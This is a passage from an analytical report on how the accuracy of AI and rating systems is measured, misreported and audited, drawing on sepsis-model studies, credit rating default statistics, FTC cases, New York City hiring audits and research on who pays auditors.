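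The requirement is hardest to meet in security, where the relevant cases are dangerous people. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous travellers, a screening tool would have to catch about 300 of them without missing any. If 1 in 1,000 travellers is dangerous, that would require screening about 300,000 people. Evaluators would also have to identify any dangerous travellers the tool wrongly cleared, but those who then did nothing would leave no evidence of the mistake.

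Slow outcomes make accuracy hard to measure for systems that change often. If a provider releases a new lending model every three months and each model predicts default within 12 months, the provider will have released four newer versions before the last loans made with the January version are a year old.

A bank can get an earlier answer by running the current version on last year's applications, whose outcomes it already knows. D'Amour notes that this is an advantage of software, since a loan officer cannot decide an old case afresh. The bank must have kept each application as it stood on the day of the decision, and the provider must not have trained the new version on those loans. The check is harder for a language model that judges businesses, because its training text may include news of which ones failed. The bank could publish this validation study next to the older version's track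 record.

Missed payments in the first three months give another early signal, although borrowers who struggle in the second year will not show up in it.

### Epic's sepsis model, 2021 to 2026

Researchers have disagreed about the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model mostly because they handled doctors' actions differently. Sepsis develops within hours or days, so slow outcomes don't explain the disagreement, and neither do small numbers.

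In a 2021 evaluation, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan found an AUC of 0.63 for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, compared with Epic's own figure of 0.76 to 0.83. They examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, during which the model scored each patient every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

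The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons why Epic's figure was higher. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria instead and left out scores that came after a clinician had already acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

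In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing mattered. They calculated the first version's AUC three times for the same 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, changing only which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
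| Only scores before staff ordered a test or treatment that suggested sepsis | 0.47 |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered such a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from cases that staff already suspected, and before staff had ordered anything, it ranked patients no better than chance. Any model will be somewhat less accurate early in a hospital stay, because it has less information. Epic replied, according to Becker's Hospital Review, that several organizations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and published evidence that it benefited patients. Both claims could be true, since an alert can help by prompting a nurse to act on a suspicion that someone already has.

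Accuracy also varied between hospitals. In a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

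Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined those nine hospitals with two Michigan studies and got an average AUC of 0.65. They also checked other Epic models. The model that predicts when a patient's condition will deteriorate had an average AUC of 0.79 in outside studies, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80. The end-of-life model had 0.76, well below Epic's 0.89.

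Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. The first outside study of this version at several health systems came out in February 2026. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the second version, while more than 100 still used the first.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained the model. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The table shows the second version's results, with the alert threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

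| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 20 would have set off an alert in Michigan but not at the other three hospitals. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or give its staff too many false alarms, even though the model ranks patients fairly well at all four.

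Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the second version's scores in that situation. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and the AUC for Michigan covers only about 70% of its sepsis patients.

Doctors' actions affected the results too. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a case that everyone missed did not count against the model. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, which might turn a false alarm into a recorded case of sepsis. This bias would make the model look better, while successful early treatment would make it look worse. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the second version, which suggests that the new alerts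 did not add many recorded cases. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version, so the comparison cannot show how either model originally affected the figures.

The silent test at Mass General Brigham avoided that problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the second version's scores for 198,494 encounters with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to assess hospitals, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and these patients are easy to rank below the seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under the research definition was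 only 0.75.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran another silent test at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, without retraining the model. The AUC was 0.86 when they calculated it the usual way, which reduces each hospital stay to its highest score. It fell to 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. At the alert threshold Epic had recommended for a first evaluation, the usual method implied 6 false alerts for every true one, and the hourly method implied 24.

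Two hospitals using the same software could truthfully publish accuracy figures of 0.62 and 0.94 unless a reporting rule fixes the definition of sepsis and which scores count. A nurse who has to answer the alerts would learn more from the hourly figures, while a hospital choosing patients for a daily watchlist might reasonably prefer one result per stay.

There is less evidence on whether accuracy declines over time. Dutta and colleagues found no change from week to week, but their study lasted less than six months and the model was never switched on. Wong and colleagues describe changes in clinicians' behavior after a model's launch as a widely recognized problem with no standard solution. A hospital could keep checking accuracy by hiding the alerts for a small random group of patients, but only while it was still unsure whether the alerts helped.

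## Can published figures mislead, and would an audit catch it?

Choices made in good faith about how to measure accuracy give one sepsis model very different figures. A company that wants to look better can make the same choices, and readers will rarely notice. There are examples in the credit rating agencies' statistics and in the accuracy claims that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has challenged.

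### Cases that drop out

The simplest way to change a failure rate is to change which cases count. S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) makes it possible to measure this effect, because it gives average results for companies over five-year periods between 1981 and 2024. In the table below, the second and third columns come from the study, and the last two are calculated from them.

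| Grade at the start | Known to have defaulted within five years | No longer rated, no known default | Default rate if unrated companies are left out | Default rate if all of them defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBB | 1.4% | 23.8% | 1.9% | 25.2% |
| BB | 6.0% | 34.3% | 9.1% | 40.3% |
| B | 16.4% | 43.6% | 29.0% | 60.0% |
| CCC to C | 48.2% | 34.7% | 73.8% | 82.9% |

Of every 1,000 companies that started at B, 164 defaulted within five years and 436 no longer had a rating at the end of that period. The default rate is 16.4% if the 436 stay in the count and about 29% (164 out of 564) if they are left out. The first figure is probably much closer to the truth, because S&P Global tries to follow companies after it withdraws their ratings and adds the defaults it learns about.

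A rating agency that stopped tracking companies once their ratings ended would have a better record. S&P Global reports that 14.8% of all the defaults in its database came after that point. If the same share applied to B-rated companies, an agency that ignored those defaults would report a default rate of about 14% instead of 16.4%, without making any false entries.

Leaving out the unrated companies raises every default rate, but it also widens the gap between the grades, which would help an agency show that it ranks borrowers well. It can make ratings look more stable too. In an example from GAO, an agency rates 100 companies BBB, withdraws 25 of the ratings and leaves the other 75 unchanged. The share that kept its grade is 75% if all 100 companies count and 100% if only the remaining 75 do. The SEC set the method for rating agencies in its 2014 instructions, but lenders and hospitals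 that use AI have no equivalent instructions.

Most rating withdrawals don't hide failures. The rating agency KBRA withdrew 11,365 ratings in the one-year periods it studied between 2011 and 2025, 10,414 of them because the borrower had repaid the debt in full. An auditor looking for hidden failures could concentrate on the other 951.

A lender has more control over which cases disappear. The hypothetical LoanCheck report counts a loan as a default when a payment is 90 days late. A bank that sold every loan at 60 days late would never record a default, and its report would list the sold loans as unresolved. Readers could see how many loans were missing but not why the bank sold them.

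### What counts as a failure

S&P Global counted 145 corporate defaults in 2024. Of these, 86 (59.3%) were distressed exchanges, where lenders agree to accept less than they are owed. An agency that counted only missed payments and bankruptcies would have reported 59 defaults for the same companies.

Agencies define default differently. The definition in Egan-Jones' *2025 Form NRSRO Annual Certification* (2025) covers missed payments and bankruptcy filings but does not mention distressed exchanges. Egan-Jones, a smaller US agency, may still treat some exchanges as defaults in practice, but a reader would need to compare its definition with S&P Global's before comparing their default rates.

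Many AI systems can either miss a real danger or raise a false alarm, so a company can advertise whichever error is rarer. The FTC alleged that Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners, falsely claimed its product would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used in a stabbing. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

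A seller of such a scanner could quote the detection rate from a high-sensitivity setting and the false alarm rate from a low-sensitivity one. Both figures would be true, but no school could get both at once. A reporting rule should therefore require both rates at the same setting, the one customers use.

### Easy cases and the best of several tests

Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the detector was only 53% accurate on general writing. The FTC's complaint suggests why. Workado said it had developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing. If the 98% figure came from tests on academic text, it could have been correct for that text and still almost useless to a blog's editor.

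Running several tests and publishing only the best result can produce a similar gap. Suppose a tool is right 70% of the time, and its developer tests it on ten separate sets of 100 cases. By chance, the best of the ten results will typically be about 77%. The developer can publish that result with a full and honest description of the test, and readers will not see the problem unless they know about the other nine.

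Companies have a similar freedom in choosing a model. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy figures and outside testing do not by themselves stop companies from choosing self-serving models.

A company's claims about accuracy are easier to check when a public test includes its competitors. IntelliVision, a face recognition company, claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged that it lacked evidence for either claim. The software ranked outside the top 100 in NIST's tests, according to *Face Value*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used about 100,000 and created variations of them.

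A complete track record includes every case, so a provider cannot report only its best test. Its figures can still mislead if it sells mainly to lenders with safe customers, whose cases are easier to judge. Reporting results for each risk band and type of customer makes this easier to see.

### A new version, a new record

S&P Global's one-year default rate for 2024 covers only companies that had a rating on January 1. The rate was 1.91% of 6,815 companies, or about 130 of the year's 145 defaults. Range Parent, a manufacturer, received its first rating on January 12 and filed for bankruptcy 35 days later, so it is not counted in the rate.

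The cinema chain AMC Entertainment completed distressed exchanges in January, May and July 2024, and S&P Global counted all three as defaults. S&P Global treats a company that emerges from default as a separate entity with a new first rating, and AMC received one after each of the first two exchanges. Under these rules, only the January default can enter the one-year default rate for 2024. S&P Global explains the rules and lists all three defaults by name, but a reader who looked only at the rate would miss two of them.

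An AI provider can restart its record far more often by renaming its product. Suppose LoanCheck's provider learns that version 4.1 understated the risk for young borrowers. It can release version 5.0, whose record is blank, and describe the old figures as out of date. The new version may be better, but for at least a year the old record is the only evidence from real use. The provider should therefore have to keep publishing it, even if it changes the product's name as well as its version number.

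### What the FTC can do about false claims

The FTC acts against false accuracy claims under a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its order requires Workado to keep the evidence behind any accuracy claim, email customers about the settlement and send compliance reports to the FTC for several years. The announced terms did not include a fine.

The FTC's approach has narrowed since 2025. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a policy of pursuing companies that make false statements about their AI products while bringing fewer cases over what the products can do. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. It reasoned that possible misuse by customers did not make the tool unlawful.

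In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems. Under the proposal, a wrong output is not necessarily a legal violation, but a company may deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are. A published default table with false numbers would fit that description well, but a lender that published nothing would have made no claim for the FTC to challenge.

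A reporting rule would give the FTC more to enforce, but the agency investigates one company at a time, usually after customers have relied on its claims. Someone else would need to check figures routinely.

### How an audit of a track record would work

For example, an audit of LoanCheck's hypothetical report on 20,000 loan applications would start before the first loan, because some of the evidence cannot be created afterward.

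1. **Record each judgment before the outcome is known.** The bank logs the applicant's reference number, the time, the system version and the stated probability as soon as LoanCheck produces a score. Each night it sends the regulator a digital fingerprint of the log, which is a short code calculated from the contents. If anyone later changes an entry, the log will no longer produce the same code. The regulator doesn't need to see any personal data for this.
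2. **Check that the register is complete.** The auditor compares the number of entries with a count from another source, such as the provider's invoices if it charges for each score. If the provider billed the bank for 20,400 scores and the register contains 20,000, the bank has to explain the other 400.
3. **Keep every version.** The auditor runs a sample of old applications through the stored copy of version 4.1 and compares the results with the logged probabilities. Chou and colleagues also recommend dated versions, so that a disputed decision can be judged by the model that made it. A language model may answer the same question slightly differently each time, so for such a system the auditor would check whether the logged answers fall within its normal range.
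4. **Get the outcomes from someone else.** For loans, a credit bureau can often show whether a borrower fell 90 days behind, even after the bank has sold the loan. Court records can show rearrests, and insurance claims can show whether another hospital treated a patient for sepsis.
5. **Recheck a random sample.** The auditor traces selected entries back to the original documents, especially cases the bank reported as successes, because hidden failures would be among them.
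6. **Recalculate the figures and penalize misstatements.** The auditor publishes an opinion on whether the report follows the rule, and the regulator decides on any penalty.

The sample in the fifth step can be small. LoanCheck's report lists 364 defaults and 9,236 loans that did not default. Suppose the bank has hidden another 100 defaults among the 9,236, which lowers the reported default rate from 4.8% to 3.8%. A random sample of 300 of those loans has about a 96% chance of including at least one hidden default. Finding one would not reveal how many there were, but it would justify checking the remaining loans.

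Penalties have to reflect the chance of getting caught. If a provider earns $1 million in extra sales by reporting a false default rate, and audits expose one false report in five, any fine below $5 million leaves cheating profitable on average. Careless mistakes deserve lighter penalties, because otherwise companies may avoid reporting difficult cases.

This procedure would catch deleted judgments, altered probabilities and most false outcomes. It would not catch a narrow definition of default or an unusually safe group of customers, because the auditor checks the report against the rule. If the rule lets each bank define default for itself, a bank with a narrow definition will pass. An auditor the bank has chosen may also have reasons to check less carefully. And an outside source can contain the same error as the company's own records, as arrest data do when police watch one neighborhood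 more closely than another.

### How much access the auditor needs

Auditors of AI systems often work with much less than the six steps require. Their access limits what they can find.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can check | What the auditor would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | Whether the numbers agree with one another | Missing cases and false outcomes |
| The ability to query the system | How the current version scores cases that the auditor supplies | Past judgments and what happened afterward |
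| Full data and code, including the register, outcomes and old versions | Every published figure, and whether the stated version produced the logged judgments | Judgments that nobody logged, and errors in outside records |

Readers can run a few useful checks on published figures. In LoanCheck's report, the 144 defaults among younger borrowers and the 220 among older ones have to add up to the total of 364. A careful fabricator would make the totals match, so these checks mostly find honest mistakes.

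An auditor who can query the system can run a new validation study, much as NIST does with face recognition software. This helps a buyer choose between products before launch. It is little help in checking a track record, because the system may have changed since last year and querying it doesn't reveal which borrowers defaulted.

For checking a track record, the outcome data matter more than the code. An auditor could recalculate every default rate in LoanCheck's report from the register and the loan accounts, but could not recalculate any of them from the code alone. The provider could keep the code on its own servers and run the old version there while the auditor watched, which would answer much of the objection about trade secrets. The auditor would need the code and training data for other questions, such as why LoanCheck underestimates the risk of young borrowers.

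### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City has the best-known law that requires companies to publish AI audit results. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

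The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.80. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require auditors to check whether the tool picks people who do the job well. A tool that chose applicants at random would get nearly perfect ratios. The audits therefore provide evidence about unfair treatment but not about accuracy.

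In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

These numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law, which applies only when a tool's output replaces or substantially assists human judgment. The city's rules define that condition narrowly. An employer that considers a score alongside other factors of equal weight can decide that the law does not cover it, without announcing that decision. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer uses no such tool or uses one without an audit.

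In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

Applicants seldom know that software has scored them, so a system that depends on their complaints will miss most violations. The fines are also modest, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts separately, however, so a large employer whose violations were noticed might still owe several hundred thousand dollars after a year.

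Regulators of lenders and hospitals would start from a better position because they already know which institutions they supervise. They could require each one to file either a track record or a signed statement that it uses no scores for the decisions the rule covers. Filing nothing would then be a violation that a clerk could find, and a false statement would be grounds for a penalty.

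## Who pays for the judgment and for the audit?

Employers in New York City choose and pay the auditors who test their hiring tools. Borrowers have similar power over the agencies that rate their bonds, because most agencies charge the borrower, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Critics say this leads agencies to inflate ratings, understating the risk of default. Economists have tested the claim in several ways, and their results help show which AI systems are likely to have a similar problem.

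### How a borrower can get a higher rating

A company planning to sell bonds can ask several agencies for a preliminary rating and, as Bai points out, reject any it dislikes without paying. A strict agency can therefore do the work for no fee, and may also lose the job of rating the company's next bond.

Published ratings could be too high even if every agency were honest. Suppose three agencies independently assess a bond that deserves a BBB. Each has a 50% chance of getting the grade right, a 25% chance of setting it one step too high and a 25% chance of setting it one step too low. If the borrower publishes the highest of the three, the published rating will be too high 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), although each agency rates too high only 25% of the time. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that this effect grows when debt is harder to assess, because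 the agencies' opinions then differ more.

A default table could show that too many BBB bonds fail, but not whether the agency was lenient or borrowers had chosen its ratings when they were mistakenly high. To tell the difference, a regulator would need the preliminary ratings that borrowers rejected. The SEC proposed in October 2009 that borrowers disclose them, but it never adopted the rule.

### Evidence that payment affects ratings

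The cleanest test of whether the payer affects the rating comes from the 1970s, when credit rating agencies began charging borrowers instead of investors. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid Standard & Poor's, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After it switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

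The increase in Standard & Poor's ratings came only in bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit quality, where the agency had most to gain from pleasing the borrower. The comparison with Moody's also rules out a general improvement in borrowers' finances as the cause. But the study compares the agencies with each other, not with later defaults, so Standard & Poor's may have been too strict before 1974 rather than too lenient afterward.

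Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied another source of pressure, competition between rating agencies. Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's between the mid-1990s and 2006, and it grew faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings were also less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and they predicted defaults less well. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency protects its reputation less carefully when competition reduces the future profits it can expect from that reputation.

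Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found that this result disappeared once they accounted for lasting differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose companies already had higher ratings for other reasons. The evidence against competition is therefore weaker than the evidence against issuer-pays.

The most direct evidence of favorable treatment comes from structured products. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are bonds that pay out from a pool of other debts. They found that one leading agency often gave a larger share of a CDO an AAA rating than its own model supported, and that the CDOs with the largest adjustments to the model's result later suffered the worst downgrades. Efing and Hau (2015) found that agencies gave better ratings to the issuers that brought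 them more business, especially on complex deals.

Other research suggests that reputation restrains agencies. Covitz and Harrison (2003), two Federal Reserve economists, studied about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and Standard & Poor's. If an agency delayed downgrades to protect its most valuable clients, most of the fall in those clients' bond prices would come before the downgrade. Covitz and Harrison found no such pattern and concluded that reputation mattered more to the agencies than fees from particular clients.

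These findings are compatible, because Covitz and Harrison studied ordinary corporate bonds. Each such company provides a small part of an agency's income, and many investors follow it closely enough to notice a late downgrade. The few banks that put CDOs together brought repeat business and sold products that outsiders could hardly assess. This explanation fits the financial crisis, when corporate ratings held up, as deHaan found, while mortgage bond ratings collapsed. Reputation seems to protect investors best when others can see the mistakes, which is also the main argument for publishing track records.

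### Attempts to change who chooses

In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a board overseen by the SEC choose the agency that gave each new structured product its first rating. The borrower would still have paid the fee and could have bought further ratings elsewhere. An agency's past performance would have influenced how much work it received, so the board would have needed comparable performance figures.

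Senator Chris Dodd called the idea sound but worried that a board might send work to an agency that could not do it, since agencies differ in size and expertise. Negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the plan that June, and Dodd-Frank ordered a study instead. The SEC dates the resulting report on assigned credit ratings to December 2012. The agency has never set up an assignment board.

The SEC's conflict rules instead leave the issuer-pays model in place and limit its effects. Agencies must disclose the conflict and manage it through written procedures. Since the 2014 rules, nobody who sells an agency's services may help decide its ratings. An older rule requires anyone who hires an agency to rate a structured product to give other agencies the information the hired agency receives, so they can publish their own opinions. Few agencies have done so, because nobody pays them to.

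The SEC bans a rating agency outright from issuing or maintaining a rating for a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. The SEC reasoned in 2007 that an agency would find it hard to stay impartial toward a client whose departure would cost it that much.

In 2013 the EU added a rotation rule for re-securitizations, which are bonds built from other structured bonds. An agency may rate them for the same originator for at most four years before it must take a break. Small agencies are exempt. The European Commission had proposed rotation for ratings much more generally, but the adopted rule covers only a small part of the market. Rotation also replaces an agency with one that knows the borrower less well. The EU's liability rule requires investors to prove at least gross negligence, so it punishes only a few extreme cases, and it does not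 change who hires the agency.

### Private credit ratings

Private credit is lending to companies by investment funds and insurers, outside the banks and the public bond markets. Rating agencies often rate these loans in a private letter that only the paying client and a few others see. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) reports that US life insurers' holdings with such ratings grew about tenfold, reaching $478 billion in 2025.

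Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that these ratings were lenient, although supporters of investor-pays might expect them to be cautious because the investor pays for them. State insurance regulators coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which bases the capital an insurer must hold against a bond on the bond's rating. The old rules sorted ratings into six categories, so an AAA bond and an A− bond needed the same capital. A reform proposed in 2017, which took effect at the end of 2021, increased the number of categories to 20, so a slightly higher rating could now save an insurer money where it previously would not have.

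The insurers that stood to lose most from the reform increased their use of private ratings more than the others did. If insurers had wanted these ratings only for confidentiality, the two groups should have behaved alike. Drexler and Polacek then compared about 10,000 privately rated bonds with about 76,000 publicly rated ones that insurers bought between 2020 and 2025:

| Privately rated bonds, compared with similar bonds that had the same public rating | Difference | Equivalent in rating notches |
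|---|---|---|
| Extra interest that investors received | 1.26 percentage points | 3 |
| Extra defaults, all bonds | 0.5 percentage points | 1 |
| Extra defaults, investment-grade bonds only | 1.3 percentage points | 3 |

A notch is the smallest step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB−. Part of the extra interest compensates investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell, so that part doesn't indicate an error in the rating. The extra defaults are better evidence of inflated ratings because they show how the rated bonds performed, as a track record does. Earlier studies had found investor-paid ratings stricter than issuer-paid ones. The insurers' case suggests that strictness depends less on who pays than on whether the payer benefits from an accurate rating.

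Others had warned about inflated ratings before this study. In July 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren warned the rating agencies in a letter that inflated ratings become more likely if companies can shop around for them, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *US Senator writes to ratings agencies after reports of 'inflating' private credit ratings* (2025). In October the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, published *The transformation of the life insurance Industry*. The paper warned that ratings on private loans held by US insurers may have been systematically inflated, while smaller agencies gained market share, the *Financial Times* reported. The paper gives its contributors' views, not an official BIS position.

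A Columbia Business School study found in June 2026 that assets with a private rating were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as those with the same public grade, The Royal Gazette reported. The rating agency KBRA disputes the method. KBRA has also objected to the use of an older NAIC comparison, in which smaller agencies' private ratings differed from regulators' own assessments by about three notches and larger agencies' by about two. The NAIC later retracted that report, according to KBRA, so its figures should carry little weight.

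In June 2026, KBRA reported almost identical stability ratios for its private and public ratings, 96.1% and 96%, and said it uses the same methods for both (KBRA 2026). But stability doesn't measure accuracy. An agency that gave a BBB to 100 loans deserving a BB, and never changed any of them, would have perfectly stable but inflated ratings. The mix of assets also differs, since private ratings make up 68.1% of KBRA's ratings of companies, financial institutions and governments but only 4.9% of its structured finance ratings. Default rates by grade, calculated separately for each type of debt, would answer the critics more directly.

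### Egan-Jones and the SEC

In late 2025 an insurance company asked Egan-Jones, which describes itself as a market leader in private placement ratings, for an unusually large number of ratings. The work would push that client above 10% of the agency's revenue, the limit in the SEC's conflict rules. Egan-Jones applied for an exemption and said the situation was unlikely to recur.

The SEC (2026) refused Egan-Jones an exemption in March. It had exempted KBRA and Morningstar's rating business while they built up their work on commercial mortgage bonds, but those agencies published their ratings, and other agencies often rated the same deals. Egan-Jones usually gives its private ratings only to the client that hired it. The SEC argued that undue influence could be more likely when outsiders cannot see a rating and so cannot challenge it. It also cited a 2022 order finding that Egan-Jones had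 willfully broken the same rule. Egan-Jones settled that case without admitting or denying the findings.

On August 12, 2026, the SEC declined to register Egan-Jones to rate asset-backed and government securities. The firm had held those registrations until 2013, when the SEC revoked them after finding that the firm had overstated its experience in both fields in its application. Egan-Jones settled that case too. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026), which opened the latest case in March, questioned when the firm had started rating such securities, whether its customers' certifications were valid, and whether it had the money and management to produce sound ratings consistently.

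Egan-Jones (2026) responded that it expected to resolve any concerns. It keeps its registrations for companies, insurers and financial institutions, so the refusal does not stop its existing private ratings business. The order is therefore poor evidence that its private ratings are inflated, but the case shows that a regulator has to check even basic claims about an agency's experience.

Insurance regulators can now act on individual ratings. An insurer must file the agency's written reasoning for a private rating. If it cannot, regulators treat the bond as if it were rated CCC, and the insurer must hold capital worth 23.8% of the bond's value. Since January 2026, officials can also challenge a rating that looks unreasonable, for example because the bond pays far more interest than others with the same grade. A bank supervisor could similarly assume a high default rate for any loans whose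 AI scores lack a track record.

### Who benefits from a wrong AI judgment

A bank or hospital usually buys the AI system that it relies on, which removes the most obvious problem with credit ratings. Loan applicants don't pay for their scores and cannot shop for a lenient one in the way that a borrower shops for a bond rating. But the payer may still prefer one kind of error:

| Judgment | Who pays | Who loses if it understates the risk | Who loses if it overstates the risk | Error the payer may tolerate |
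|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bond rating | Borrower | Investors | Borrower | Understating |
| Private rating for an insurer | Insurer | Insurer and its policyholders | Insurer, which must hold more capital | Understating |
| Score for a loan the bank keeps | Bank | Bank | Applicant, and the bank through lost business | Overstating |
| Score for a loan the bank sells | Bank | Buyer of the loan | Applicant, and the bank through lost fees | Understating |
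| Sepsis alert | Hospital | Patient, and the hospital through longer stays and lawsuits | Staff who answer false alarms | Either |
| Threat score | Police force | Possible victims | The person flagged | Overstating |

The conflict is weakest for a bank that keeps its loans, because it bears the losses when its AI system approves people who then default. Good borrowers whom the system turns away are worse off because they have no contract with the provider.

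When the bank sells its loans, the incentives come much closer to issuer-pays, because the bank earns a fee for making the loan and someone else takes the loss. The provider may have the same interest. Upstart earns much of its revenue from fees on loans that banks make through its platform, and investors buy many of those loans. Upstart also has reasons to be accurate, since investors will stop buying if too many borrowers default. But those investors need default rates by risk band before the losses arrive.

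Payment can also push an AI system toward refusal. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, the companies that review treatment requests receive a share of the spending their reviews avert, adjusted for quality. Clinicians reversed more than half of the AI's refusals in Texas, which is a good reason to publish each company's reversal rate. Patients did not choose the system, and those who give up after a refusal may not be counted in the reversals.

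Rules that reward low risk estimates can distort a deployer's own model even when no outside provider is involved. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied German banks after regulators let them use internal models to calculate how much capital they needed. The banks systematically underreported the risk of their loans, and those with more to gain underreported it more. An AI model would have the same problem if a bank used its estimates to set capital. The bank would benefit from choosing a model that understated defaults, because it would face lower capital requirements and could lend more.

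The conflict is strongest in policing, where a police force loses little when a threat score wrongly flags someone. The person flagged cannot opt out of the score, whereas investors harmed by inflated ratings can at least stop buying the bonds.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor chosen and paid by the provider has the same conflict of interest as a rating agency paid by the borrower. Raji and colleagues list selection, payment and rotation as the main tests of an auditor's independence. They also warn that many AI policies rely on audits that the audited company commissions, pays for and controls.

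The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years on an experiment covering 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the experiment made four changes:

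1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of payment from the plant.
3. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterward.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were closer to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

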